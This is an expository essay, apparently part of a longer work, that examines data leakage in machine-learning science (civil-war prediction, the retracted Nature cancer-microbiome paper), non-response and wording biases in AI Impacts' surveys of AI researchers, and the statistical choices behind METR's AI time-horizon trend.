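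The mistake was to choose the predictors before setting any cases aside for testing, the same circularity that Vul's team found in brain imaging. With 50 cases, a random predictor typically has a correlation of about 0.14 with the classes, positive or negative. For the best 100 of 5,000 predictors, the average is about 0.38 by chance alone. Because the choice used all 50 cases, these chance correlations extend to the cases later used for testing. On each chosen predictor, a test case's value lies on average about 0.4 standard deviations towards its own class. A single shift of that size is nearly useless for classification, but 100 of them add up to about 40 standard deviations, while the random variation in the sum is only about 10, so the classifier is almost always right.

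To avoid this in cross-validation, a researcher has to choose the predictors again in every round, without using the test cases. The measured error then returns to about 50 per cent. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (2019) quotes the textbook's rule, which is to leave out samples "before any selection or filtering steps are applied". The textbook allows an exception for steps that ignore the classes, such as keeping the predictors that vary most, but the 2019 paper questions whether even those steps are safe.

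The mistake is easy to make because narrowing down a long list before building a model seems sensible. *K-fold cross-validation*, a set of Stanford course notes, warns students against the mistake with the example of a researcher who picks 20 genes out of 1,000 to classify 200 people as having cancer or not.

### Eight kinds of leakage

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines leakage as a false relationship between the predictors and the outcome that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. It distinguishes eight types.

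| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No test set | The researcher measures errors on the training data | A model that has memorized its cases gets a perfect score |
| Joint preparation | The researcher prepares training and test data together | Someone copies rare cases to balance the data before splitting it, so copies of one case land on both sides |
| Joint selection | The researcher uses all the cases to choose predictors | The textbook's 100 random predictors |
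| Duplicates | The same case is in both sets | A toxicology study had repeated entries on both sides |
| Illegitimate predictor | A predictor gives away the answer | A model predicts high blood pressure from the use of drugs that treat it |
| Leakage from the future | The model trains on data from after the test period | A model trained on the 2010s "predicts" a war in 2005 |
| Related cases | Training and test cases are not independent | Both sets include tissue images from the same patient, but the claim is about new patients |
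| Unrepresentative test set | The test cases differ from those the claim is about | A study of autism diagnosis leaves out the borderline cases |

A program can find exact duplicates, whether they are chemical compounds or test questions that also appear in an AI model's training data. Recognizing an illegitimate predictor, however, requires knowing the subject and the purpose of the model. Kapoor and Narayanan did not subdivide that type of leakage because the judgement is so specific to each problem. Finding related cases can also take knowledge of the subject. A researcher who predicts what proteins do, for example, has to know that proteins come in families, and that splitting a family between the training and test sets makes the test too easy.

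Kapoor and Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton who specialize in machine learning, were correcting other scientists who had borrowed their field's tools, often as ready-made software that requires little expertise. But much of Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence came from reviews by researchers who had found the errors in their own fields. Expertise in machine learning does not prevent leakage. Narayanan reports several such failures in his own applied work and expects more.

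In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields. Their list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had 648 papers in 30 fields when they last updated it in May 2024. One review of 171 law papers supplied 156 of the 648. Kapoor and Narayanan do not claim that the papers are a representative sample, so the total can't show how common leakage is. They regarded their 2023 total as a minimum, since most reviewers had read only the papers and not the code. The total also depends on which problems they count. Their 2022 preprint, which has the same title as the list, included all 62 papers in a radiology review as affected, but the current list includes only 16 of them.

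### Predicting civil wars

Political scientists had begun to predict civil wars from facts such as a country's income, poverty and form of government. Several reported that complex models, such as random forests, did this much better than logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan searched the literature and found 12 papers that focused on predicting civil war, used separate test data and shared their complete code and data. Four of them, all published in leading journals, contained leakage, and these were the only four that claimed complex models were superior.

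In one of the four papers, David Muchlinski and colleagues filled in missing values in the training and test data together. If this step also uses the record of where wars broke out, the filled-in values can contain information about the outcomes the model is meant to predict. Two of the other papers reused this filled-in data. In the fourth, the predictors included stand-ins for civil war.

Once Kapoor and Narayanan had corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. Researchers had designed the logistic regressions decades earlier to explain past wars, not to predict new ones. Leakage had raised the regressions' scores too, but the complex models had gained more from it because they were more flexible. *What is a claim in ML-oriented research* (2021), a post on Gelman's blog,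 adds that the corrected models did no better than a rule that predicts war wherever there was one the year before and peace everywhere else.

Kapoor and Narayanan could not have found any of these errors from the papers alone; they needed the code. They needed little knowledge of political science to see that researchers had prepared the training and test data together. But to recognize the variables that stood in for war, a critic has to know what each variable measures. For instance, a count of soldiers killed by rebels would almost define a civil war, so a model that used it would not be forecasting one.

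Another of Kapoor and Narayanan's objections required no knowledge of politics. Nine of the 12 papers gave no measure of uncertainty when comparing models. One of these papers tested its model on data with only 11 outbreaks of war and reported an AUC of 0.85. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95, so the model's lead over simpler models could easily have been due to chance.

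In the papers they could check, their results removed the published evidence that machine learning predicts civil wars better than older methods. They could not check papers whose code or data were private, and their results do not rule out that machine learning could do better. Hand had suspected similar problems with other claims about new classifiers.

### Microbes in tumours

The cancer-microbiome dispute was harder to settle. In 2020, Gregory Poore, Rob Knight and colleagues reported in *Nature* that most major types of cancer have their own mixture of microbes. Their paper, *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, used DNA and RNA records from tumours and blood, and most of their machine-learning models were 95 to 100 per cent accurate. The finding raised the possibility of a blood test for cancer, and a company formed to develop one.

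Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) rejected the result in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*. The critics knew the field. Abraham Gihawi worked at a medical school in Norwich, and Steven Salzberg's group at Johns Hopkins specialized in analysing genetic sequences. One of the critics' laboratories had developed Kraken, the program Poore's team used to identify microbes.

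Gihawi and colleagues first became suspicious because the models relied on organisms that live in the ocean, in plants or in extreme environments. In the model for a cancer of the adrenal gland, the most important predictor was *Hepandensovirus*. "Well, that's a shrimp virus!" Salzberg told Retraction Watch, for *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA to cancer* (2024). A statistician looking only at the numbers would have had no reason to pick out that name. The implausible organisms prompted the team to look for errors, though they did not consider this a fatal flaw in itself.

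The first error was in matching the genetic sequences. A sequencing machine produces millions of short fragments, called reads. Poore's team had removed the reads that matched a human genome and compared the rest with a database of microbes. But more than a million human reads remained in the average sample. Some of the bacterial genomes in public databases were also unfinished drafts that contained stretches of human DNA by mistake. The human reads matched those stretches, so the program counted them as bacteria.

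Gihawi and colleagues tested this explanation on one bladder tumour, in which Poore's team had reported 327,985 reads from *Streptococcus*. Gihawi's team found one such read when they used a database of complete genomes. They then searched the leftover reads against 10,270 *Streptococcus* genomes, including drafts, and got about 1.4 million matches, 98 per cent of which were human DNA. When they added the human genome to the database, the matches fell to 10,792.

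The critics had to know about the quality of genome databases to find this error, and general training in statistics does not cover that. They found the second error by comparing numbers. Poore's team had *normalized* the counts, adjusting them to remove differences between laboratories. All 79 adrenal cancer samples had a raw count of zero for the shrimp virus, but after normalization 71 of them had the same value, 3.078874655. Only 77 of all the other samples had a value that low. A model could therefore use this value to identify most adrenal cancers, although the virus had not been detected in any of them.

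The critics next selected 12,803 tumours and 66 kinds of microbe for which every raw count was zero. They ran the original team's code on the normalized values. The models had a median sensitivity of 94 per cent and a median specificity of 90 per cent. Gihawi and colleagues concluded that normalization had encoded the cancer type in the data, though they did not know exactly where the procedure had gone wrong.

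### The defence and the retraction

Poore, now publishing as Sepich-Poore, and his colleagues stood by their conclusion. In *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024), they replied that the normalization had never used the cancer type. When they analysed each sequencing centre separately, models trained on raw counts did as well as those trained on normalized ones. This is evidence that normalization did not create all the accuracy. But the raw counts still included human reads misclassified as bacterial, so the result doesn't show that the accuracy came from microbes.

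The defenders also estimated that only about 1 per cent of the genomes in their databases contained human DNA. Ge, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*, explain why even this much contamination can cause large errors. Some sequences are repeated so often in the human genome that hundreds of thousands of human reads can match a single copy in one bacterial genome. The team, which included several of the earlier critics, extended the comparison to 25 cancer types and found that half of the original counts were at least 56 times too high. Their method could still detect real microbes, and found large amounts of human papillomavirus, a known cause of cervical cancer, in 50 of 64 cervical tumours.

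Sepich-Poore and colleagues had also repeated their work with cleaner databases and with the critics' own procedure, and said they still found a distinct microbiome for each type of cancer. *Nature* had experts review both sides, then retracted the paper in June 2024 because some findings were affected and the evidence no longer supported the corresponding conclusions. All the authors agreed to the retraction, although Knight later maintained that the paper's major conclusions were true, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*.

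The argument about normalization continued after the retraction. Austin and Korem (2025), in *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features*, showed that a column of zeros can become informative without any leakage. Both had helped to write the 2024 defence. They used a common adjustment that replaces each microbe's share of a sample with

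ln(microbe's share / geometric mean of all shares in the sample)

The geometric mean is an average based on multiplying values instead of adding them. Since zero has no logarithm, analysts first substitute a tiny number, such as 0.000001. In simulated data, Austin and Korem gave one group of samples a typical geometric mean of 0.018 and the other 0.0009. For a microbe that was absent from every sample, the two groups then had typical values of

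ln(0.000001 / 0.018) = −9.8 and ln(0.000001 / 0.0009) = −6.8

The formula uses no labels and no other samples, so it cannot cause leakage. The value for the absent microbe depends on the rest of the sample. Austin and Korem applied this adjustment to the four microbes that Gihawi and colleagues had highlighted. They found a similar pattern in three, though one of those three already differed between cancers in the raw data. They added that they had neither validated the original study nor ruled out leakage.

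Interpreting the test with all-zero counts correctly took some knowledge of how biologists adjust such data, although the test had looked like a proof of leakage that required no knowledge of the subject. In *Reply to Austin and Korem*, Salzberg (2025) accepted their theoretical arguments but denied that these undermined his team's results. He challenged them to find *Thiorhodospira*, a bacterium that lives only in a Siberian soda lake, in kidney cancer. The challenge missed their point, since they had warned against reading any biology into the adjusted values. But Austin and Korem had left the misidentified human reads out of their analysis, and a legitimate adjustment cannot turn human DNA into bacterial DNA. The case against the paper is therefore stronger on sequence matching than on leakage.

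Other researchers had already built on the data. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin withdrew a 2022 paper on predicting cancer survival and drug response, explaining in *Retraction Note* that they could not reproduce its results with an updated method. Salzberg told The Hospitalist that he could not prove there is no cancer microbiome, only that the ones Knight's group reported do not exist. *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer*, a 2026 review, warns that contamination can determine the results in tumours and blood, where microbes are scarce, but matters less in stool, where they are plentiful.

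### Checklists

Kapoor and Narayanan proposed that researchers fill in a *model info sheet* of 21 questions about leakage. The researcher must argue that the test data had no influence on training, that every predictor is legitimate, and that the test cases represent those the claim is about. Kapoor and Narayanan judged that the sheet would have exposed the leakage in all four civil-war papers, but they already knew what the errors were. They acknowledged that reviewers cannot verify the answers without the code and data, and that subtle errors may survive if neither the researchers nor the reviewers understand machine learning.

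The two also helped create REFORMS, a checklist for reporting scientific studies that use machine learning, which covers other errors as well as leakage. Authors and referees decide which items are relevant to each study. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* cited the cancer paper as an example of leakage, before Austin and Korem disputed that diagnosis. A checklist could have made Poore's team explain the normalization. But researchers who did not know that draft bacterial genomes contain human DNA could have answered every question about leakage honestly and still counted human reads as bacteria.

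To measure whether checklists reduce leakage, someone would have to compare the code of similar studies that did and did not use one. An earlier obstacle is getting researchers to use reporting standards at all. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 article that proposes a checklist for studies of AI summaries of medical texts, a review found that 211 of 216 such studies did not refer to any reporting standard.

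## How much do surveys of AI researchers tell us?

Kapoor and Narayanan could test models of civil war on wars that had already happened. Nobody can yet check a forecast of what AI will do in the 2040s, so people who want one often turn to the opinions of AI researchers. The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It has run four, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the report on the 2024 survey, came out in September 2026.

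In the first two rounds, AI Impacts invited people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it added four more venues, wrote to about 20,000 authors and paid participants $50. About 15 per cent of those invited took part. For the 2024 round, Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent. After removing people it had invited by mistake, AI Impacts had 1,580 respondents.

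| Round | Respondents | Even chance that machines do every task better | Even chance that machines can do every occupation | Median chance of extinction or something similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 10% (general wording) |

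The risk question was broader than many headlines suggested. Its general version asked for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts accepts that many respondents may have had something other than literal extinction in mind.

The median answer to that question doubled between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. Most people answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median straight from 5 to 10 per cent.

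These figures are good evidence about the future only if the respondents represent AI researchers and AI researchers can forecast. The two conditions are independent, so even if every AI researcher had replied, they could all be wrong.

### How much could the missing 90 per cent matter?

AI Impacts put the 2024 risk question in three versions. Of the 1,489 people who answered one of them, 51 per cent gave a probability of at least 10 per cent. Nobody knows what the people who did not reply would have answered, but arithmetic sets limits. If r is the response rate and p is the share of respondents who gave at least 10 per cent, then

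lowest possible share of all those invited = r × p

highest possible share = r × p + (1 − r)

With a response rate (r) of 10 per cent and a share among respondents (p) of 51 per cent, the true share lies between about 5 and 95 per cent. If the response rate is instead calculated as 1,489 answers out of 19,874 invitations, the range widens slightly, to between 4 and 96 per cent. The median could be anywhere from 0 to 100, because fewer than half of the group replied.

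These limits require no knowledge of AI and no assumptions about who replied. They are also too wide for most purposes. A narrower range requires a judgement about how much more willing worried researchers were to take part. Cornfield's team handled Fisher's gene in a similar way, by working out how strong it would have to be. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagined that researchers concerned about risk were three times as likely to answer. He estimated that a reported share of 40 per cent would then really be about 20. In general, if concerned researchers are k times as likely to reply,

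true share = p / [p + k(1 − p)]

The table applies this to the 2024 figure of 51 per cent and an overall response rate of 10 per cent. "Concerned" here means anyone who would give a probability of at least 10 per cent.

| How many times as likely concerned researchers were to reply | Their response rate | Response rate of the others | True share who are concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 51% |
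| 2 | 15% | 7% | 34% |
| 3 | 20% | 7% | 26% |
| 5 | 30% | 6% | 17% |
| 10 | 54% | 5% | 9% |

A twofold or threefold difference in response rates is easy to imagine, so the survey is weak evidence that half of AI researchers are this concerned, but much better evidence that a substantial minority are. The true share could be below 10 per cent only if more than half of the concerned researchers replied, compared with one in twenty of the others. Concerned researchers could also have been less likely to reply, in which case 51 per cent is too low.

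### The case that the bias is small

Grace defends the survey in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, using mainly data from 2023. She argues, among other things, that the risk questions could not have attracted participants, because the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15 per cent of those invited took part, and about 15 per cent of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. So more than 80 per cent of those invited apparently never saw the questions and can't have been put off by them.

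Some invitees may still have recognized the sender or followed the links to earlier surveys. Grace tried different combinations of logos and affiliations in 2022 and got similar response rates, although she says this was not a careful experiment. Similar rates would not rule out bias, because a logo could attract some concerned researchers and repel as many unconcerned ones. The vague invitation probably gave less protection against bias in December 2024, after the 2023 results had made headlines around the world.

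Another argument is that few people dropped out. In 2023, 95 per cent of those who answered at least one question reached the last page. Grace works out the worst case, in which the people who left or skipped the risk questions were the least concerned, and the medians are still 5 per cent. This almost rules out bias from people leaving partway through. She also argues that if many researchers disliked the risk questions enough to refuse the survey, more people would have left on reaching them. That is less convincing, because someone who has already started and expects $50 has a reason to finish that a person reading the invitation doesn't.

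Her best evidence is that respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5 per cent, so people with a strong interest in the subject did not produce the 2023 result. But this comparison leaves out researchers who have thought about the subject and didn't take the survey because they objected to it. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that he declined after reading the questions, many of which he thought came from a "doomer" perspective.

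AI Impacts also looked up details of people who had not replied. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of those invited. People with a first degree from Asia were also less likely to reply, and those who replied gave higher estimates of risk, so correcting for this would raise the overall estimate. Like the weights in the Santa Clara survey, these comparisons miss any differences within a group between people who replied and people who did not.

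Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 as a better test. If AI Impacts chose those people at random and their answers differed from everyone else's, the difference would indicate which way the reluctant researchers lean. A survey methodologist could design this experiment without knowing anything about AI.

Some critics pointed instead to AI Impacts' funding from groups linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a possible threat to human survival. Like the airline founder's donation to Stanford, the funding might explain a bias but doesn't show that there is one.

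### When the wording changes the answer

The respondents' forecasts for tasks and occupations are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too. Yet in 2024 respondents put the automation of every task at 2042 and of every occupation at 2098, 56 years later. The gap was even larger in earlier rounds.

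In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which covers the 2022 and 2023 rounds, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues say they don't know why the answers about tasks and occupations differ. AI Impacts randomly assigned the two questions to different people, so no individual contradicted themselves. It asked only the people answering the question about tasks to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, which may have reminded people how much some jobs involve. AI Impacts could test this by leaving out the earlier questions for half of the respondents.

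The dates also depend on whether the survey asks for a number of years or a probability. In 2023, half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take until machines had a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of doing every task better than people. Their median for a 50 per cent chance was 20 years. The other half estimated the probability that machines would do so within a given number of years. Their median was only 30 per cent for 20 years, and reached 50 per cent for 40 years.

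The risk question has a similar problem. AI Impacts used a general version, one limited to the next 100 years, and one limited to disasters caused by losing control of AI. The last two are special cases of the first, so neither can be more probable. But in 2023 one of them had a median of 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the general version. Different people answered each version, and rounding may have exaggerated the difference. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* mentions another survey in which a similar question had a median of 2 per cent.

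The most extreme example comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. Ezra Karger and colleagues gave some people examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower than with the usual format. A change that large would turn 5 per cent into roughly 1 in 20 million. Grace describes the participants only as a group of respondents, and she knows of no other study that has found the effect, so AI researchers may not react the same way.

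She also doubts that AI researchers write 5 per cent when they mean something tiny, since a person rounding 0.0001 per cent to a whole number would write 0 or 1. This is a good answer if people have a definite probability in mind but express it badly, and a weaker one if they make up a number when asked. In that case, a percentage scale may raise the number and an example about lightning may lower it. A survey methodologist can show that the format matters, but needs other evidence to decide which format gives better forecasts. Testing both formats on rare events whose frequency is known could provide it.

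Surveys can also differ in both who answers and how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard University answered a slightly altered version of the general risk question. The median answer before the event was in the 40 to 60 per cent range. The audience had chosen to attend, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years after the researchers, so nobody can tell how much each difference affected the result.

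### From three answers to one date

In the 2023 survey, each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, which AI Impacts combined into a single forecast of 2047 for the whole field. Tom Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) examines that procedure. Adamczewski develops software that turns a few such answers into a full probability curve. AI Impacts published his analysis and plans to use his code in future rounds of the survey.

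The original procedure first fits a standard curve, the gamma distribution, to each person's answers. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't match all three answers. One respondent gave a 90 per cent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve made it 99.98 per cent. Adamczewski used more flexible curves that match every answer exactly, and the combined forecast hardly changed.

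To combine the curves, AI Impacts took the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year, whereas Adamczewski preferred the median. Suppose three people put the chance of full automation by 2050 at 5, 10 and 90 per cent. The mean is 35 per cent and the median is 10. If their figures for 2150 are 20, 95 and 99 per cent, the mean is 71 per cent and the median is 95. The mean therefore starts higher and ends lower, which spreads the forecast over more years. Adamczewski had very little confidence that the median was an improvement. He could not sensibly average the years, because a few people had given enormous numbers. The mean wait for an even chance of automating every occupation was about 784,000 years, compared with a median of 70.

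His most important change was to treat tasks and occupations as two wordings of one question and give them equal weight.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 (2116 in the published paper) | 2843 |
| Both together, median of probabilities | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

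Merging the questions gives a headline date 26 years later than the one for tasks alone. Adamczewski argues that people will quote a single date whatever AI Impacts does, and that they have been choosing the earlier one. Of 20 articles he checked that cited the 2023 survey, six gave only the date for tasks, one gave the dates for both tasks and occupations, and 13 gave neither.

He is right about the selective quotation, but 2073 is a compromise between two answers that can't both be right. If the question about tasks is the better one, merging the two answers makes the forecast worse. To decide which question is better, we would have to work out what AI researchers imagine when they think about a task or an occupation, and we can't learn that by averaging their answers.

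Adamczewski also recommends showing the range of opinion. The published charts showed a confidence interval for the average forecast, which gets narrower as more people reply, even if they disagree as much as before. By his analysis, a quarter of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1 per cent, and another quarter put it above 60 per cent.

### Researchers who were never invited

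A survey's response rate covers only the people who were invited. Any survey methodologist would ask who was left out, but answering that requires knowing how AI research works. AI Impacts invited people who had published at six venues. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts accepts that this probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less at those venues.

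That matters if company staff think differently. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, in which academics were more sceptical than researchers at the leading companies about explosive growth in AI's abilities. If the same is true more widely, the survey's dates may be later than they would be with more company staff, though 25 interviews are too few to establish the size of the difference. On risk, the 2023 respondents from industry and from universities both gave median estimates of at least 5 per cent, but those from industry worked for employers that still let them publish.

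Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that the survey also left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. An outsider could not have named those conferences or known that people who publish there often have other priorities. Mitchell had ignored her own invitation to the survey, and she suspected that such surveys attract junior people with less email to answer.

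Dietterich, Mitchell and Tim van Erven all work in AI, and some of their objections required that background. Dietterich pointed out that some questions told respondents to assume machines will eventually outperform people at every task, which not every AI researcher accepts. Van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the survey and later regretted it, objected that the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction or what it would be able to do. Other complaints, such as Mitchell's about junior people, would also apply to surveys of other professions.

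### Can AI researchers forecast AI?

Even a perfect sample would not show whether AI researchers know when machines will be able to replace surgeons. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Ballantyne would call the question hybrid, because it also concerns surgery, robotics and costs. An AI researcher who answers it confidently may be trespassing too. Dietterich doubted that most respondents had carefully analyzed the risks, and Grace's best argument about bias strengthens his point. People who can barely remember thinking about a subject are unlikely to have joined a survey because of it, but their forecasts are also unlikely to be well founded.

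The answers themselves give little reason for confidence. *Thousands of AI Authors* reports that the forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, after moving by only one year in the previous six. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys. Forecasters should respond to surprising news, but a change this large means that the 2022 respondents had not expected the progress of the following 15 months.

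AI researchers also disagree widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the middle 90 per cent of the 2023 answers to the general risk question ran from 0 to 70 per cent. The commentator Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, argues that outsiders can usually trust a consensus of experts, but that there is none on this question. Agreement alone would not make the answers reliable either. The 2026 paper reports that when AI language models were asked the same question, the middle 90 per cent of them answered between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. The models learned from much of the same text, so they may share the same errors.

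Averaging many guesses helps only if their errors are fairly independent, and researchers who follow the same news and talk to the same colleagues may be wrong in the same direction. A statistician can point out this problem but would need forecasts whose dates have passed to measure it. Some of the survey's forecasts can be checked soon. In 2023, for instance, respondents gave AI at least an even chance of being able to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028.

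Grace offers a more modest defence, which is that the survey was meant partly to test the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Researchers don't need to be good forecasters for this purpose. The response rate doesn't need to be high either, because about 760 of those who answered in 2024 gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, whatever the non-respondents believe.

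The Forecasting Research Institute instead questions the same experts repeatedly in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such methods, reports that the median expert on the panel expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. According to Portfolio, the panel's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

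The panel has also had a dispute over wording. *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement, stated that the average expert gave a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030 and a 28 per cent chance of slow progress. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum compared this with the full report and argued that the Institute had quite possibly misreported the answers. Anyone can investigate that complaint by comparing the summary with the question the experts received, without knowing how fast AI is improving.

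The description of rapid progress is also difficult to interpret. It includes AI that writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. An expert might choose it as the closest of the three scenarios without expecting all four achievements. The 23 per cent would then overstate the chance that all four happen. The forecast could be hard to score in 2030 for the same reason if, for example, AI outcompetes every software engineer but has not written a Pulitzer-worthy novel.

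## What can statisticians say about AI trend lines?

An analyst can forecast AI progress by measuring how fast AI has been improving and extending the trend, instead of asking experts when it will reach some level. The best-known trend comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon was about 4 minutes for an early version of GPT-4 and more than 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released less than three years later. Critics inside and outside METR have questioned how it turns test results into a trend and how far anyone can extend that trend.

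### From test results to a doubling time

METR gives each model about 230 tasks, mostly in software and research, that would take a person anything from one second to more than 20 hours. The model usually makes eight attempts at each. METR then fits a *logistic curve*, an S-shaped curve that describes how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. In a March 2026 study of its own assumptions, METR gives a formula equivalent to

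success rate = 1 / [1 + (t / h)^β]

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, meaning the value of t at which its success rate is one half, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as t increases. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the curve predicts success on 98 per cent of one-minute tasks, 82 per cent of one-hour tasks and 30 per cent of 48-hour tasks. The 80 per cent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or about 1 hour 11 minutes in this example.

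In the second step, METR plots the logarithms of the leading models' horizons against the models' release dates and fits a straight line. A straight line through logarithms means the horizon doubles at regular intervals. If the logarithms are to base 2, the slope is the number of doublings per year, and dividing 365 by the slope gives the doubling time in days.

### Which years count?

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a doubling time for each of three periods. The table extends each trend line from a horizon of 12 hours, roughly that of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

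| Models included | Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 44 hours | 159 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 83 hours | 571 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 206 hours | about 3,500 hours |

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so the two-year forecasts run from just under a month to 21 months. Anyone can see from this range how much the forecast depends on the starting year. An analyst who picks the year after looking at the data also has some of the freedom that produced false positives in psychology. METR gives a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the figure since 2023 but none for the figure since 2024, which is based on fewer models.

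But the recent speed-up may be real. *Reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, became a larger part of AI development in this period. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. Statistics alone can't show whether reinforcement learning explains the speed-up, because answering that requires knowing how companies train their models.

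The estimated trend also depends on the choice of tasks. For its January 2026 edition, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, because the new tasks lowered the estimates for early versions of GPT-4 by up to 57 per cent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent. METR thinks the new tasks are an improvement, but says they probably reflect a slightly different underlying trend.

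### Choices in fitting the curve

In March 2026, METR found a mistake in its own analysis. Its software penalised steep curves, a common way to prevent overfitting, and this made every fitted curve too shallow. For the strongest models, which passed most of the tasks, the shallower curves put the point of 50 per cent success at longer tasks, which overstated their time horizons. Removing the penalty lowered recent horizons by up to 20 per cent.

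The March study then tried other reasonable choices, mostly on Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon of about 12 hours was near the limit of what the tasks could measure. When METR changed all of the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, which looks absurd. Under a logistic curve, a strong model should almost never fail an easy task, so a few careless failures force the curve to be shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50 per cent at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve could be steeper and reach 50 per cent at a shorter length.

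METR compared several curves by leaving out a family of similar tasks and predicting the results on it. Curves with the same steepness for every model predicted best, and they would put the horizon of Opus 4.6 at a little over 8 hours. Leaving out the tasks whose text is public lowered the estimate to about 7 hours, mainly because the model did very well on a few public research tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained on them.

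The human times contain errors too. METR estimates that 80 per cent of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of its researchers' guesses within a factor of four. Many of the tasks with the longest recorded times are therefore probably shorter than recorded. METR tried to estimate the effect by adding extra noise and extrapolating back to zero noise. This suggested that allowing for the errors could lower the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40 per cent, though METR was very unsure of the size of the reduction.

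Errors like these affect the level of the trend more than its slope. If METR lowered every horizon by 30 per cent, the doubling time would stay the same, and the trend would reach any given horizon about half a doubling later, or 46 days at the fastest of METR's three rates. Errors confined to the newest models would change the slope, but only slightly over the full series, in which horizons differ by a factor of thousands. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, which uses METR's results file with data to April 2026, gives doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 since 2023. These are close to the January figures, despite the correction and the newer models.

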